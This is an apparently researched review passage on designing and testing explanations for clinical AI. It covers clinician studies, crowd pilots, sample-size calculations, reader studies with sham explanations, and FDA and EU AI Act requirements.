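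*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of the developers as they tried to make the model useful to three clinicians. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanation they would need to trust the model. The clinicians couldn't answer, even when shown mock-ups. They knew little about AI and were busy thinking about their patients.

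The developers considered building several explanations and comparing them in a laboratory, but this would have cost too much. Instead, they took the system into the clinic with no explanation, hoping the clinicians' questions would show what was missing. The head of the clinic approved a trial with ten babies, and the team recruited nine. The clinicians could see each prediction only after deciding on the baby's further treatment.

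The model gave the first baby a 1% risk, and the clinicians agreed and asked for nothing more. It also gave the second baby 1%, but the clinicians had noticed slightly worrying signs and planned another examination in three months. A specialist whom the paper calls Hanne asked, "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" She wanted to find out whether the model was assessing the baby as she did, not how it worked.

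The developers then spent three days observing the clinicians. During one discussion, a clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video and her two colleagues did not. She replayed a ten-second stretch three times, pointing at the screen, until they agreed. None of them described the signs in words, so an interview would probably not have revealed how they agreed. The developers reasoned that if the system marked the stretches of video with the highest risk, clinicians could replay them and judge for themselves.

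By the time the third baby came in, they had made a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. The baby's overall predicted risk was 8%, but the graph rose near the end. Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little on its own. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said.

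That was not quite true, because the graph, like a heat map, showed where the model had found a higher risk but not what had raised it. The clinicians themselves identified the clenched fist as the cause, but the model may have reacted to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may read their own reasoning into such a system and trust it too much.

The clinicians first clearly disagreed with the model's prediction on the eighth baby. The model predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and formally assessed the baby's movements, and the baby did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

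The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. They later realized that they wanted these explanations themselves, because they felt responsible for the model's predictions. The case is good evidence that observation can uncover a need that clinicians can't describe.

The study by Sporsem and colleagues does not show that the graph improves diagnosis. They do not report which babies had cerebral palsy. If each of the nine babies had a one-in-ten chance of having it, the probability that none did is 0.9⁹, or 39%. Watching the eighth baby more closely could have led to earlier treatment or to months of needless worry for the parents. The developers judged the graph by whether clinicians trusted the system, and two of the paper's four authors were also informants in the study.

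### The design process step by step

A sensible first step is to observe clinicians and describe how they reach the diagnosis now, including what information they have at each point and how they settle disagreements. Observation is slow, and hospitals may not allow it. Sporsem's 73 hours of observation covered only one clinic, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. Habits also vary between departments. An emergency doctor in the study by Bergomi and colleagues liked the decision tree because it resembled the flowcharts such doctors follow in their heads, whereas specialists in infectious diseases take longer and weigh more factors. A team that observed only one of these departments could easily design the wrong explanation for the other.

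The next step is to ask what the clinician has to decide, then list the possible actions and the facts that would change the choice between them. For the heart failure tool, the cardiologist has to decide whether to call the patient today, change a drug or wait. One cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that a risk of 83% meant little by itself, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call immediately. A developer who asks "What explanation would you like?" may never hear this. Asking only one profession can also fail, because nurses and doctors may need the same tool for different decisions.

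The team can then sketch several explanations for the decision, preferably with a real patient's values. Sketches reveal misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. Haas and colleagues showed 15 participants a table of three counterfactuals, each a separate set of blood values that would have lowered the predicted risk. Six participants misread the rows as measurements taken one after another. Some of the content was also medically unsound. One cardiologist said that a sodium value in the table would be "incompatible with life", and warned that another row might prompt someone to give an unnecessary blood transfusion.

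Laypeople might well have misread the table too, but they would probably not have noticed the dangerous values. Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years of experience, had already checked the explanations for plausibility, yet the interviews still found problems, so approval from one or two experts is not enough. It took fifteen interviews of about half an hour each to find these problems before anyone used the tool on a patient, which is some of the best evidence for involving clinicians early.

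Then the team should try the sketches on real cases to see which predictions clinicians accept and what they say about the reasons. This step fails if the AI makes no mistakes in the sample. An AI that is right 90% of the time would make two errors on average in 20 ordinary cases, but there is a 12% chance that it would make none. The team therefore has to deliberately include cases that the AI gets wrong. It should also record each clinician's own diagnosis before showing the AI's.

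The team has to test each revised explanation on new cases. It also risks making the explanation match what clinicians expect instead of what the model did. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, used LIME to find the two features that most influenced a diagnosis. If medical experts had not listed those features as relevant to the disease, the researchers replaced them with less influential features that the experts had listed. The resulting text made medical sense even if the model had relied on something irrelevant. A doctor reading it could not notice that problem, which is one of the main things an explanation should reveal.

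The last step is to watch clinicians use the system with patients. Only this can show whether they open the explanation on a busy day and whether they still read it after several months. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians trust it. This is plausible, but their interviews were about a prototype, so they could not observe the change.

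The main obstacle is getting access to live clinical practice. Haas and colleagues point out that European rules generally require a system to be approved as a medical device before clinicians test it there. Approval requires developers to show that the system is transparent, which is hard to do without such a test. The Norwegian team could test its system in the clinic because the trial counted as research. But the clinicians saw the predictions only after making their decisions, so the team could not learn how the graph would affect a clinician who was still deciding.

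### When explanations contradict each other

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and a design team has to decide which to show. Rahman and colleagues presented this problem to their 14 participants. The tool in their study predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's existing alarm. For one patient, the first explanation gave most weight to the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, while the second did not mention it. For another patient, both explanations included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

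The conflict didn't trouble most participants, as long as the prediction was correct. They would examine the patient whatever the explanation was. This makes sense for an alarm, because every explanation leads to the same first action, but it may not hold for a diagnosis. Suppose an AI predicts pneumonia, and one explanation points to a fever while the other points to swollen ankles. Swollen ankles might make a doctor think of heart failure, which needs different treatment.

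Conflicting reasons may also do harm, though the interviews offer only slight evidence of this. A senior doctor who said that disagreement between explanations was not a problem also said that information out of context could make them less certain. This study can't show whether such doubt would be useful, because every prediction in it was correct. Showing clinicians the conflict could help them catch errors if explanation methods disagree more often when the AI is wrong, but it would mostly waste time if they disagree just as often when it is right.

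### The explanations doctors write themselves

Another way to design an explanation is to copy the ones that doctors give each other. Liedeker and colleagues asked eight physicians in neurology and epilepsy care to diagnose ten real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which looks like epilepsy but has a psychological cause. The physicians first wrote their own diagnosis and a short justification. They then rated three explanations that the researchers had made by inserting features into fixed sentences:

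- The attribution explanation named two features that supported the diagnosis.
- The counterfactual explanation said which features would have led to each of the other two diagnoses.
- The exclusion explanation named two features that ruled out each of the other diagnoses.

In their own justifications, the physicians most often said that the case was typical of the disease. The next most common approach was to exclude other diagnoses, followed by listing symptoms. Yet they gave the exclusion explanations low ratings and preferred the attribution explanations, which resembled their lists of symptoms. Most would not have used any of the three kinds of explanation to explain a case to a colleague, even though they found them fairly easy to understand.

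The physicians may have objected to how little evidence the system used to rule out another disease, rather than to ruling one out. The system's sentence relied on two features, whereas a specialist who writes that nothing suggests another diagnosis has considered the patient's whole history. In later interviews, the physicians complained that the explanations took the same form whether the case was simple or ambiguous, and that they had no information about how reliable the predictions were.

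In their written justifications, the physicians most often argued that a case was typical, but none of the three explanations showed whether it was. A system could support that argument by showing how closely the patient resembles earlier patients with the same disease. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen attribution and missed this option.

But doctors write justifications for colleagues who already trust their training. "A typical case" is useful coming from an epilepsy specialist because the listener knows roughly what the specialist has seen. The same words from an AI could persuade a doctor without giving them anything to check. The study can't show whether any of the explanations would improve diagnosis, because all eight physicians gave the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases before they saw any explanation, which left little room for improvement.

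### Legal worries

Clinicians may also want explanations that protect them if something goes wrong. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about an imagined AI that recommends drug doses. The researchers asked about confidence and possible mistakes without mentioning the law, to avoid steering the answers.

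All ten participants worried that physicians would follow the AI without thinking, which could count as negligence. Some were also unsure how to document their decisions. One physician feared that a record of rejecting the AI's advice might be used against them in a lawsuit. Another consults a specialist before prescribing and documents the consultation as protection. It is unclear whether consulting an AI would offer similar protection.

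Most of the physicians said they would disregard the AI if its conclusion differed from theirs, because following it might expose them to more liability. This would remove much of the AI's value, since it could not correct their mistakes. When the model's prediction for the eighth baby differed from Hanne's view, she looked again. Her behavior may be a better guide to how clinicians would respond, because she was reacting to a real prediction about a real child, while the physicians were describing what they would do with an imagined system. But her team had made its treatment decision before seeing the prediction, and the trial was officially research.

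The interviews suggest that designers should place the AI's reasons next to sources physicians already rely on, such as clinical guidelines and specialists' notes. The physicians treated everything on the screen as part of the explanation. One said they would doubt all the other information if the AI's reasons omitted a known risk of a drug. Mansi and Riedl also recommend telling physicians how records of their AI use might be used in a legal case.

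These are physicians' beliefs about the law, and Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that physicians often misjudge their legal risk. A design team would need a lawyer to say what the records mean legally. Better information on the screen would also solve only part of the problem. The Dutch clinicians in the interviews that Mingels and Penders reanalyzed reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with an AI's errors, and a hospital has to provide that support.

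### Preferred explanations and better decisions

The most serious objection to designing with clinicians is that they may choose explanations for the product that don't help them, or that make their decisions worse. Crowd workers preferred the less safe explanation when they made decisions about food, and the doctors Kayser and colleagues tested gave their highest ratings to the text that misled them most.

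The COVID-19 study seems to support the objection. SHAP was the favorite explanation, and the clinicians agreed with the AI in 86% of cases, although half the predictions were wrong. Ten clinicians judged ten cases each, so even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks. The clinicians saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, so no one can tell which explanation, if any, affected their answers. The study had no prediction-only arm, and the clinicians did not record their own decision first. They also saw all the correct predictions before any wrong ones, which may have encouraged them to trust the AI. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, but some of those patients were probably borderline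 cases in which either decision was reasonable.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, provide better evidence that clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to an explanation's effect. They recruited health care workers through Prolific and analyzed the answers of 28, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors. Each participant estimated two patients' risk of a heart attack before and after seeing an AI's prediction, once with an explanation and once without. The researchers measured how far the prediction moved the estimate:

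weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's estimate − first estimate|

The AI's answer was always 100%, so someone who moved from 40% to 59% would have a weight of advice of 19/60, or about 0.32. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (P = .002). Yet most participants were dissatisfied with the explanation, and it did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the system or intended to use it. Researchers relying only on a questionnaire would have missed the explanation's considerable influence on participants' estimates.

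That influence helped in this experiment because all the patients went on to have a heart attack. The same explanation might have moved people just as far toward a wrong prediction. Explanations can also increase trust in a poor model. In the heart failure study, 11 of the 15 participants said that SHAP increased their trust in the predictions or helped them judge when to trust them, although Haas and colleagues state that their model is not good enough for clinical use.

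Designing explanations with clinicians and measuring clinicians' performance are useful for answering different questions. The table shows which method suits each question.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the clinician have to decide, and with what information? | Observation and interviews |
| Can clinicians read the explanation correctly? | Trying out sketches |
| Is its content medically possible and safe to act on? | Trying out sketches with specialists |
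| Does it help clinicians to reject wrong predictions and accept right ones? | An experiment with both kinds of prediction |
| Is it better than the prediction alone? | An experiment with a prediction-only arm |
| Do clinicians keep using it? | Observation in the clinic |

Interviews revealed that some doctors were reading the rows of the counterfactual table as a sequence. An experiment could have shown that doctors perform badly with the table, but it would not have revealed this misreading. The interviews couldn't show whether a corrected table would lead to better decisions. Clinicians' preferences matter because they may ignore an explanation they dislike, but a developer should not treat a preference for an explanation as evidence that it works.

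This reply justifies involving clinicians in design only if their contribution eventually leads to better decisions, which is unproven. None of the studies described here tests whether clinicians diagnose more accurately with an explanation designed with clinicians than with a standard one. The closest is the 2024 melanoma experiment, in which two dermatologists advised on the display, but it compared the explanations with predictions alone, not with an ordinary heat map.

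The cerebral palsy system would be a good subject for the missing experiment. Researchers could use old videos of children whose diagnosis is now known, and recruit clinicians who had no part in the design and so no attachment to it. All the clinicians would see the same predictions, some of them wrong. One group would see only the overall risk, a second would also see a standard explanation such as a heat map over the baby's body, and a third would see the graph. A fourth group could see a sham graph with the five-second stretches in random order. If clinicians did equally well with the real graph and the sham, the benefit would come from watching the video again, and the hospital could get the same benefit by asking clinicians to rewatch it.

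## When crowd studies are useful and how to combine them with clinician studies

An experiment with four groups of specialists, such as the one proposed for the cerebral palsy system, would need far more specialists than most teams can recruit. Crowd workers can't replace them, but they can settle some questions beforehand so that fewer require specialists.

### What crowd workers can test well

Crowd studies are cheap enough to repeat. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues paid 272 adults on Prolific $4 each, plus a bonus of up to $4, to guess whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. Each made 40 guesses that counted, in about 15 minutes. Even with full bonuses for everyone, the total would have been about $2,200, or 20 cents per guess, before the platform's fees. In a pilot study on loan decisions, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations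 in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the bonuses for all 121 participants could have totaled at most $58.

Crowd studies are also quick. A developer can test a chart on 50 people in the morning, correct the label that confused them, and test the new version on 50 others in the afternoon. This is harder with clinicians, because those who tested the first version already know the chart, and there may be no others to ask.

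Many faults in a display have nothing to do with medicine, so crowd workers can reveal them, such as a button that people overlook or an axis they misread. Color is another example. About one man in 12 has trouble telling red from green, and the fraud analysts' explanations used those colors. A crowd study with 150 men would include about 12 such people, while a group of eight male radiologists has an even chance of including none. A crowd pilot would probably have shown that people misread the rows of Haas and colleagues' counterfactual table, but not that one row had a sodium value no living patient could have.

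If the product is for patients, crowd workers may be better participants than doctors, but they still differ from the patients who will use it. The average participant in the income study was 37, for example, whereas many people worried about a mole are much older. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends that developers include participants with the limitations that a disease can cause. Its example is diabetes, which can damage eyesight and the nerves in the hands. A developer of an app for diabetics should therefore recruit diabetics. Some platforms let researchers select participants by their health.

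Crowd studies can also test general theories, such as whether people check an AI more carefully when checking takes less effort. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance on AI, cautions that studies with crowd workers give only a general idea of how people make decisions with an AI. It recommends also measuring reliance among a tool's actual users. Most of the studies in the review used novices.

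### How many people a study needs

The best argument for crowd workers is statistical. Suppose people are right 75% of the time with the AI's prediction alone, and an explanation would raise this to 80%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is then about:

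n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.75 and p₂ is 0.80. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 decisions per group.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because a skilled person tends to be right on many cases. If each person judges m cases, and ρ is the correlation between any two of that person's results, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 12 cases per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.55. Each group then needs 1,090 × 1.55 / 12, or about 141 people, and an experiment with four groups needs 564 people. If the correlation were 0.10, each group would need 191 people.

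Prolific can supply 564 laypeople within days. Xu and colleagues recruited 623 laypeople for their dermatology experiment but only 153 primary care physicians, about 38 per display. With 38 people per group and the same assumptions, a study could reliably detect only gains of about nine points or more.

Over-reliance is harder to measure than accuracy, because only the cases that the AI gets wrong count. Suppose the AI is wrong on three of each person's 12 cases, and people correct half of its errors. With 141 people per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation had lowered the share of errors corrected from 50% to 40%. They would need about 570 people per group to detect a fall to 45%.

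Researchers need fewer people if everyone sees all the displays, each with different cases. They can then compare each person's results across displays, so differences in skill between people matter much less. The total number of people needed is about 1,090 × (1 − ρ) divided by the number of cases per display.

| Design for comparing four displays | Cases per person | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
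| Each person sees one display | 12 | 564 |
| Each person sees all four | 12 (3 per display) | 346 |
| Each person sees one display | 48 | 308 |
| Each person sees all four | 48 (12 per display) | 87 |

Recruiting 87 specialists is ambitious but not unrealistic. The 2024 melanoma experiment reduced the number of participants needed even further by showing the same photographs under every condition, which also canceled out differences in difficulty between photographs.

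However, the formula for this design assumes that an explanation helps everyone equally, and the ten clinicians in the ultrasound experiment reacted very differently from one another. People also improve with practice, so each participant should see the displays in a random order. Someone who has noticed a ridiculous explanation in one part of the experiment may distrust the AI in the next. Adding participants can't make up for having too few cases. If 1,000 people judge the same 12 moles, the researchers will know very precisely how an explanation affects decisions about those moles, but not whether it has the same effect for other moles.

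The same arithmetic shows why a null result from a few dozen clinicians is weak evidence. A study with 20 clinicians per group and 12 cases each has only about an 18% chance of detecting a true gain of five points. If it found no difference at all, its confidence interval would run from about nine points worse to nine points better, which would not rule out serious harm from the explanation.

Positive results from small studies are also unreliable. In this example, a difference must exceed nine points to be significant, so any study that detects the true five-point gain will overestimate it by more than 80%.

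Even the larger experiments with physicians are too small to detect modest effects. According to RSNA, a professional society for radiologists, each of the 220 physicians in the X-ray experiment by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues read eight X-rays. Even if all 1,760 of those decisions were independent, they would fall short of the 2,180 that two groups need in the example above.

### Would the result hold for doctors?

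A large crowd study measures an effect precisely, but the effect may be different in clinicians. The result is most likely to hold for clinicians if it depends on abilities that both groups have, such as reading a chart. The two groups should also be about equally accurate without the explanation, particularly on the cases the AI gets wrong, and should make the same kind of decision under similar conditions. Even then, the results may differ, so researchers should confirm at least one of the main findings with clinicians before relying on the rest.

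The advice for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of these conditions. The abstract opens with the risk that physicians will follow wrong recommendations or dismiss right ones, then describes an experiment in which 272 people tried five ways of telling users how reliable an AI is. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not help, but giving information about its performance on similar past cases did. The researchers use these results to recommend how to design clinical systems and train their users.

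The abstract does not identify the 272 participants, but they were almost certainly the Prolific workers who guessed strangers' incomes. The income study had the same number of participants, the same five conditions and the same main results, and all four of its researchers also worked on the 2026 paper, which has five authors.

In the income study, participants saw facts such as a Californian's age, education and working hours. An AI that was right on 80% of the cases helped four of the five groups.

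| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

These displays don't give a reason for the prediction, so they aren't explanations as defined here. But transferring the result to physicians poses the same problem.

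| Condition for transfer | Did the income study meet it? |
|---|---|
| The result depends on shared abilities | Partly. Anyone can read a percentage, but it takes knowledge of the subject to overrule the AI well |
| Similar accuracy without the AI | Unknown. The laypeople were almost as accurate as the AI, which may not be true of physicians |
| The same kind of decision | No |
| Similar working conditions | No. Participants learned the correct answer after every guess |
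| Confirmation with clinicians | No |

Behzad and colleagues chose the task partly because income decisions, unlike medical diagnosis, need no expertise, which made participants easier to find. They also wanted a task that mattered to the public and was close to everyday life.

Participants did not report understanding the AI any better with the more informative displays, and Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI "through exposure rather than explanation". In the income study, participants made 50 predictions, including ten for practice, and saw the right answer immediately after each one. This feedback matters to the conclusion because a physician may wait months to find out whether an AI was right, or never find out.

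Some of the advice is doubtful even for laypeople. Showing the accuracy for similar people led to better results than working without AI, but the researchers collected data for the group without AI separately rather than assigning people to it at random. The gain over showing the prediction alone was 2.5 points, with a P value of about .14, judging from the published standard errors. Showing the confidence score worked at least as well as showing the accuracy for similar people.

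The results published in 2025 suggest the opposite of another claim in the abstract, that the AI's accuracy for similar people was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that both this accuracy figure and the confidence score were misleadingly high for four of them. On those four, the odds of following the AI were 1.9 times as high when people saw the accuracy figure as when they saw the prediction alone, and 2.8 times as high when they saw the confidence score. The accuracy figure was therefore less harmful than the confidence score, but the difference between them was not significant. The accuracy figure did help when it was low, because it made people more likely to reject a wrong prediction.

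The income study suggests a hypothesis worth testing on physicians, that people use a reliability figure for the case they are judging and do worse when the figure is misleading. Medicine would add difficulties, such as figures based on few similar patients. If the AI was right for 11 of the 12 most similar past patients, the screen would show 92%, but the AI's true accuracy for such patients could easily be anywhere from 65% to 98%.

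### From computed checks to the clinic

A developer can combine the methods by starting with the cheapest and giving clinicians only the questions that remain.

Computed checks come first because they need no participants. In *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn that explanations produced after a model's training may not be faithful to how it reached its decision. If a heat map highlights one edge of a mole, the developer can blur that edge and see whether the melanoma score falls further than when they blur a random patch of the same size. They can also replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. Hou and colleagues review models with built-in explanations, which may be more faithful. These models need the later stages too, because a faithful explanation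 can still confuse a doctor.

The developer next runs a crowd pilot, asking people what each part of the display means and noting where they go wrong. The developer should discard a display only for a fault that would also mislead clinicians, such as a color scale that people read backward. A display should not be discarded for having the lowest diagnostic accuracy in the pilot, since it might be the best one for clinicians. If each clinician sees one display, reducing four candidates to two cuts the number of clinicians needed later from 564 to 282.

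Small sessions with clinicians, designed with the methods of the previous section, can then reveal medical errors and show whether the explanation suits their decisions. FDA cites an experiment by Faulkner in which 60 people used software with known problems. Random groups of five found 86% of the problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. These were ordinary usability problems, though. If only one specialist in 20 would notice a dangerous omission, a group of 15 has a 46% chance of missing it (0.95¹⁵).

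A reader study, in which clinicians diagnose past cases, can then measure whether the explanation improves their decisions. If it does, the hospital can start using the system with patients. At first the AI can run without showing clinicians its output, while the hospital measures its accuracy on local patients. Once clinicians see the output, the hospital should record how often they open the explanation and how often they overrule the AI, then compare those decisions with what happened to the patients. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends that, even before a model's accuracy is established, hospitals document how clinicians review and override it.

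The developer may have to return to an earlier stage because of what a later one finds. For example, if clinicians ask for a different kind of explanation, the developer needs to run computed checks on that explanation too.

### A reader study with four arms

The reader study should have four conditions: no AI, the prediction only, the prediction with its explanation, and the prediction with a sham explanation. The sham should look genuine but contain nothing relevant to the case, as in the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues. If the explanation is a heat map, researchers could use one from another patient with the same predicted disease.

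| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction only and no AI | The effect of the prediction |
| Real explanation and prediction only | The total effect of adding the explanation |
| Real explanation and sham | The effect of the explanation's content |
| Sham and prediction only | The effect of adding something that looks like an explanation |

If the real explanation and the sham both make clinicians accept more predictions, right and wrong, then the explanation works by persuasion.

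The arm without AI also shows how many of the AI's errors clinicians would have avoided on their own. Researchers therefore don't have to ask for an unaided diagnosis before every prediction, a step that could change how people treat the AI's answer.

The study must include cases the AI gets wrong, and the researchers should choose them in advance. These cases should include missed diseases and false alarms, and some should pair a wrong prediction with a convincing explanation, since an accurate description attached to a wrong diagnosis did the most harm in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. The errors should come from the actual model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded studies with a simulated AI from their review of medical explanations because a simulation can leave out the limitations of real models and explanation methods.

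Suppose each clinician reads 48 cases, 12 in each arm, and the AI is wrong on four of the 12. By the formulas above, about 90 clinicians would be enough to detect a five-point change in accuracy, or a ten-point change in the share of the AI's errors they correct. That may be feasible for common professions. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) recruited 87 optometrists to judge 20 cases online, and measured how often those with AI support accepted its wrong predictions. AI with explanations improved their referrals, but they still did worse than the AI alone. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since the optometrists always worked without the AI first.

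Realistic prevalence conflicts with the need for enough errors when the disease is rare. If a fifth of the patients in a clinic have the disease, researchers can easily include it in about ten of the 48 cases. If one patient in 200 has it, most participants would never see a case at the realistic rate, so researchers have to include more. The AI's error rate raises the same difficulty, because clinicians may be more suspicious of an AI that is wrong on a third of the cases than of one that is wrong on a tenth.

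Researchers can reweight the results to match the AI's real accuracy. To check whether this is valid, they can give another group of clinicians a set of cases with the normal share of disease and AI errors. If this group accepts correct predictions about as often as the others do, the weighted results are more credible. The errors should appear at random points in the sequence, because people who see several early on may not trust the AI afterwards.

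### Professional sleep scorers

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with three of these four arms. Eight professionals each searched about 12 hours of recordings for arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep that show up in brain activity. Doctors use the number of arousals to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnea, but scorers often disagree about where they occur.

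Participants scored some recordings by hand, some with an AI that only marked arousals, and some with an AI that also explained its marks. The explanation highlighted the signals that had contributed most in the minute around each suspected arousal. Participants had the AI's help either from the start or only to check scoring they had already done.

The scorers did significantly better with AI than without it, and they differed less from one another. When they used the AI to check their scoring afterward, the version with explanations improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over the version without. This fits the idea that explanations are most useful to someone who already has an answer to compare them with. But checking afterward took longer, as did using explanations, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. Seven of the eight said they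 would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

The comparison between the two versions is better than most because both arms included the AI's predictions, but the transparent version also displayed the AI's confidence and the threshold at which it marked an arousal. Either of these could have caused the improvement, even if the highlighted signals had no effect. A sham arm with the same confidence and threshold display but irrelevant highlights would have separated the effect of the highlights from the effect of the added display.

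The standard of correctness may also have favored the AI. Teams with AI beat unaided experts when both were judged against the clinical scoring that the researchers had used to train the model. A scorer who had good reasons to disagree with that scoring would lose points when working alone and gain them by copying the AI. Kraft and colleagues recognized the problem and also derived a consensus from several people's annotations.

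Their main measure, the F2-score, is a good example of choosing a measure to fit the clinical purpose. It combines recall (the share of true arousals found) with precision (the share of marked arousals that are real):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

A scorer with 90% recall and 60% precision gets 0.82, while one with 60% recall and 90% precision gets 0.64. The score therefore penalizes missed arousals more than false ones, which a clinician can delete. It doesn't show whether a patient would get a different diagnosis. The diagnosis depends more on the number of arousals in a night than on their exact position, so the researchers also analyzed the counts.

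With eight participants, the study can detect only large and consistent effects. If researchers only count how many people improve, seven out of eight is not significant (P = .07). Sleep scorers at other hospitals have other habits and might also respond differently. But the study tested the right people on their own task, and its results justify a larger study.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

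In their official documents, regulators ask for representative users and understandable information, but not for evidence that an explanation improves diagnosis.

According to FDA's 2016 guidance, the most important consideration in choosing participants for final usability testing is that they represent the intended users. The manufacturer's employees should take part only in rare cases. The guidance generally calls for at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Health professionals and laypeople count as separate groups, and so do professionals in different specialties if their specialty would affect how they use the device. Fifteen crowd workers therefore could not replace 15 dermatologists, although a version sold to the public would need to be tested with suitable laypeople.

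These recommendations cover explanations because users see them on the screen, but the guidance contains no separate test for them. The minimum of 15 also applies to testing with a different purpose from a reader study. This testing, which FDA describes as mainly qualitative, aims to find what causes users' errors, not to measure how often they occur. A company could follow the guidance closely and still not know whether its explanation increases over-reliance.

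FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, lists four criteria that a program must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. One excludes software that analyzes medical images, and FDA counts ordinary photographs as medical images if the software uses them for a medical purpose. An AI that diagnoses moles or sore throats from a smartphone picture is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. So is diagnostic software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

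Another criterion comes closer to requiring an explanation, because the software must let health professionals review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unusual data. FDA considers this kind of review unrealistic for urgent decisions, because people under time pressure are more likely to follow the software's recommendation.

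The criterion does not require a particular method, such as SHAP. A developer could meet it by showing which guideline the software applied and which of the patient's values matched that guideline. FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check that they have met the criterion, but it does not ask for an experiment on diagnostic accuracy. The criterion applies only to software that developers want to keep outside device regulation, so it does not oblige the maker of an X-ray classifier to explain anything. Both FDA documents are nonbinding, and companies may use other approaches that satisfy the law.

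DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first, small-scale studies of an AI in live clinical use. Its checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care, and give the number of users as well as patients in the summary. Readers can then tell whether a system for emergency physicians was tested by emergency physicians.

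The group that wrote DECIDE-AI considered an item on whether users can interpret the AI's output but left it out. *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* explains that a system's clinical value may not depend on its interpretability. The group also omitted users' trust, because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it. Both decisions are reasonable for a general checklist, but researchers can report every item without mentioning whether anyone understood the explanation. The guideline also covers only reporting, not study design.

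The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on high-risk systems, including diagnostic AI that needs an outside assessment as a medical device. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reports. For AI in medical devices, they will now start on August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the duties on transparency and human oversight.

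Article 13, on transparency, will require developers to make a system clear enough that the hospital using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. Article 14, on human oversight, will require developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule it.

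A heat map might help a developer meet these duties, but so might clear instructions and a well-designed screen. Neither article prescribes a type of explanation, specifies how many clinicians must test it, or requires developers to show that it improves diagnoses.
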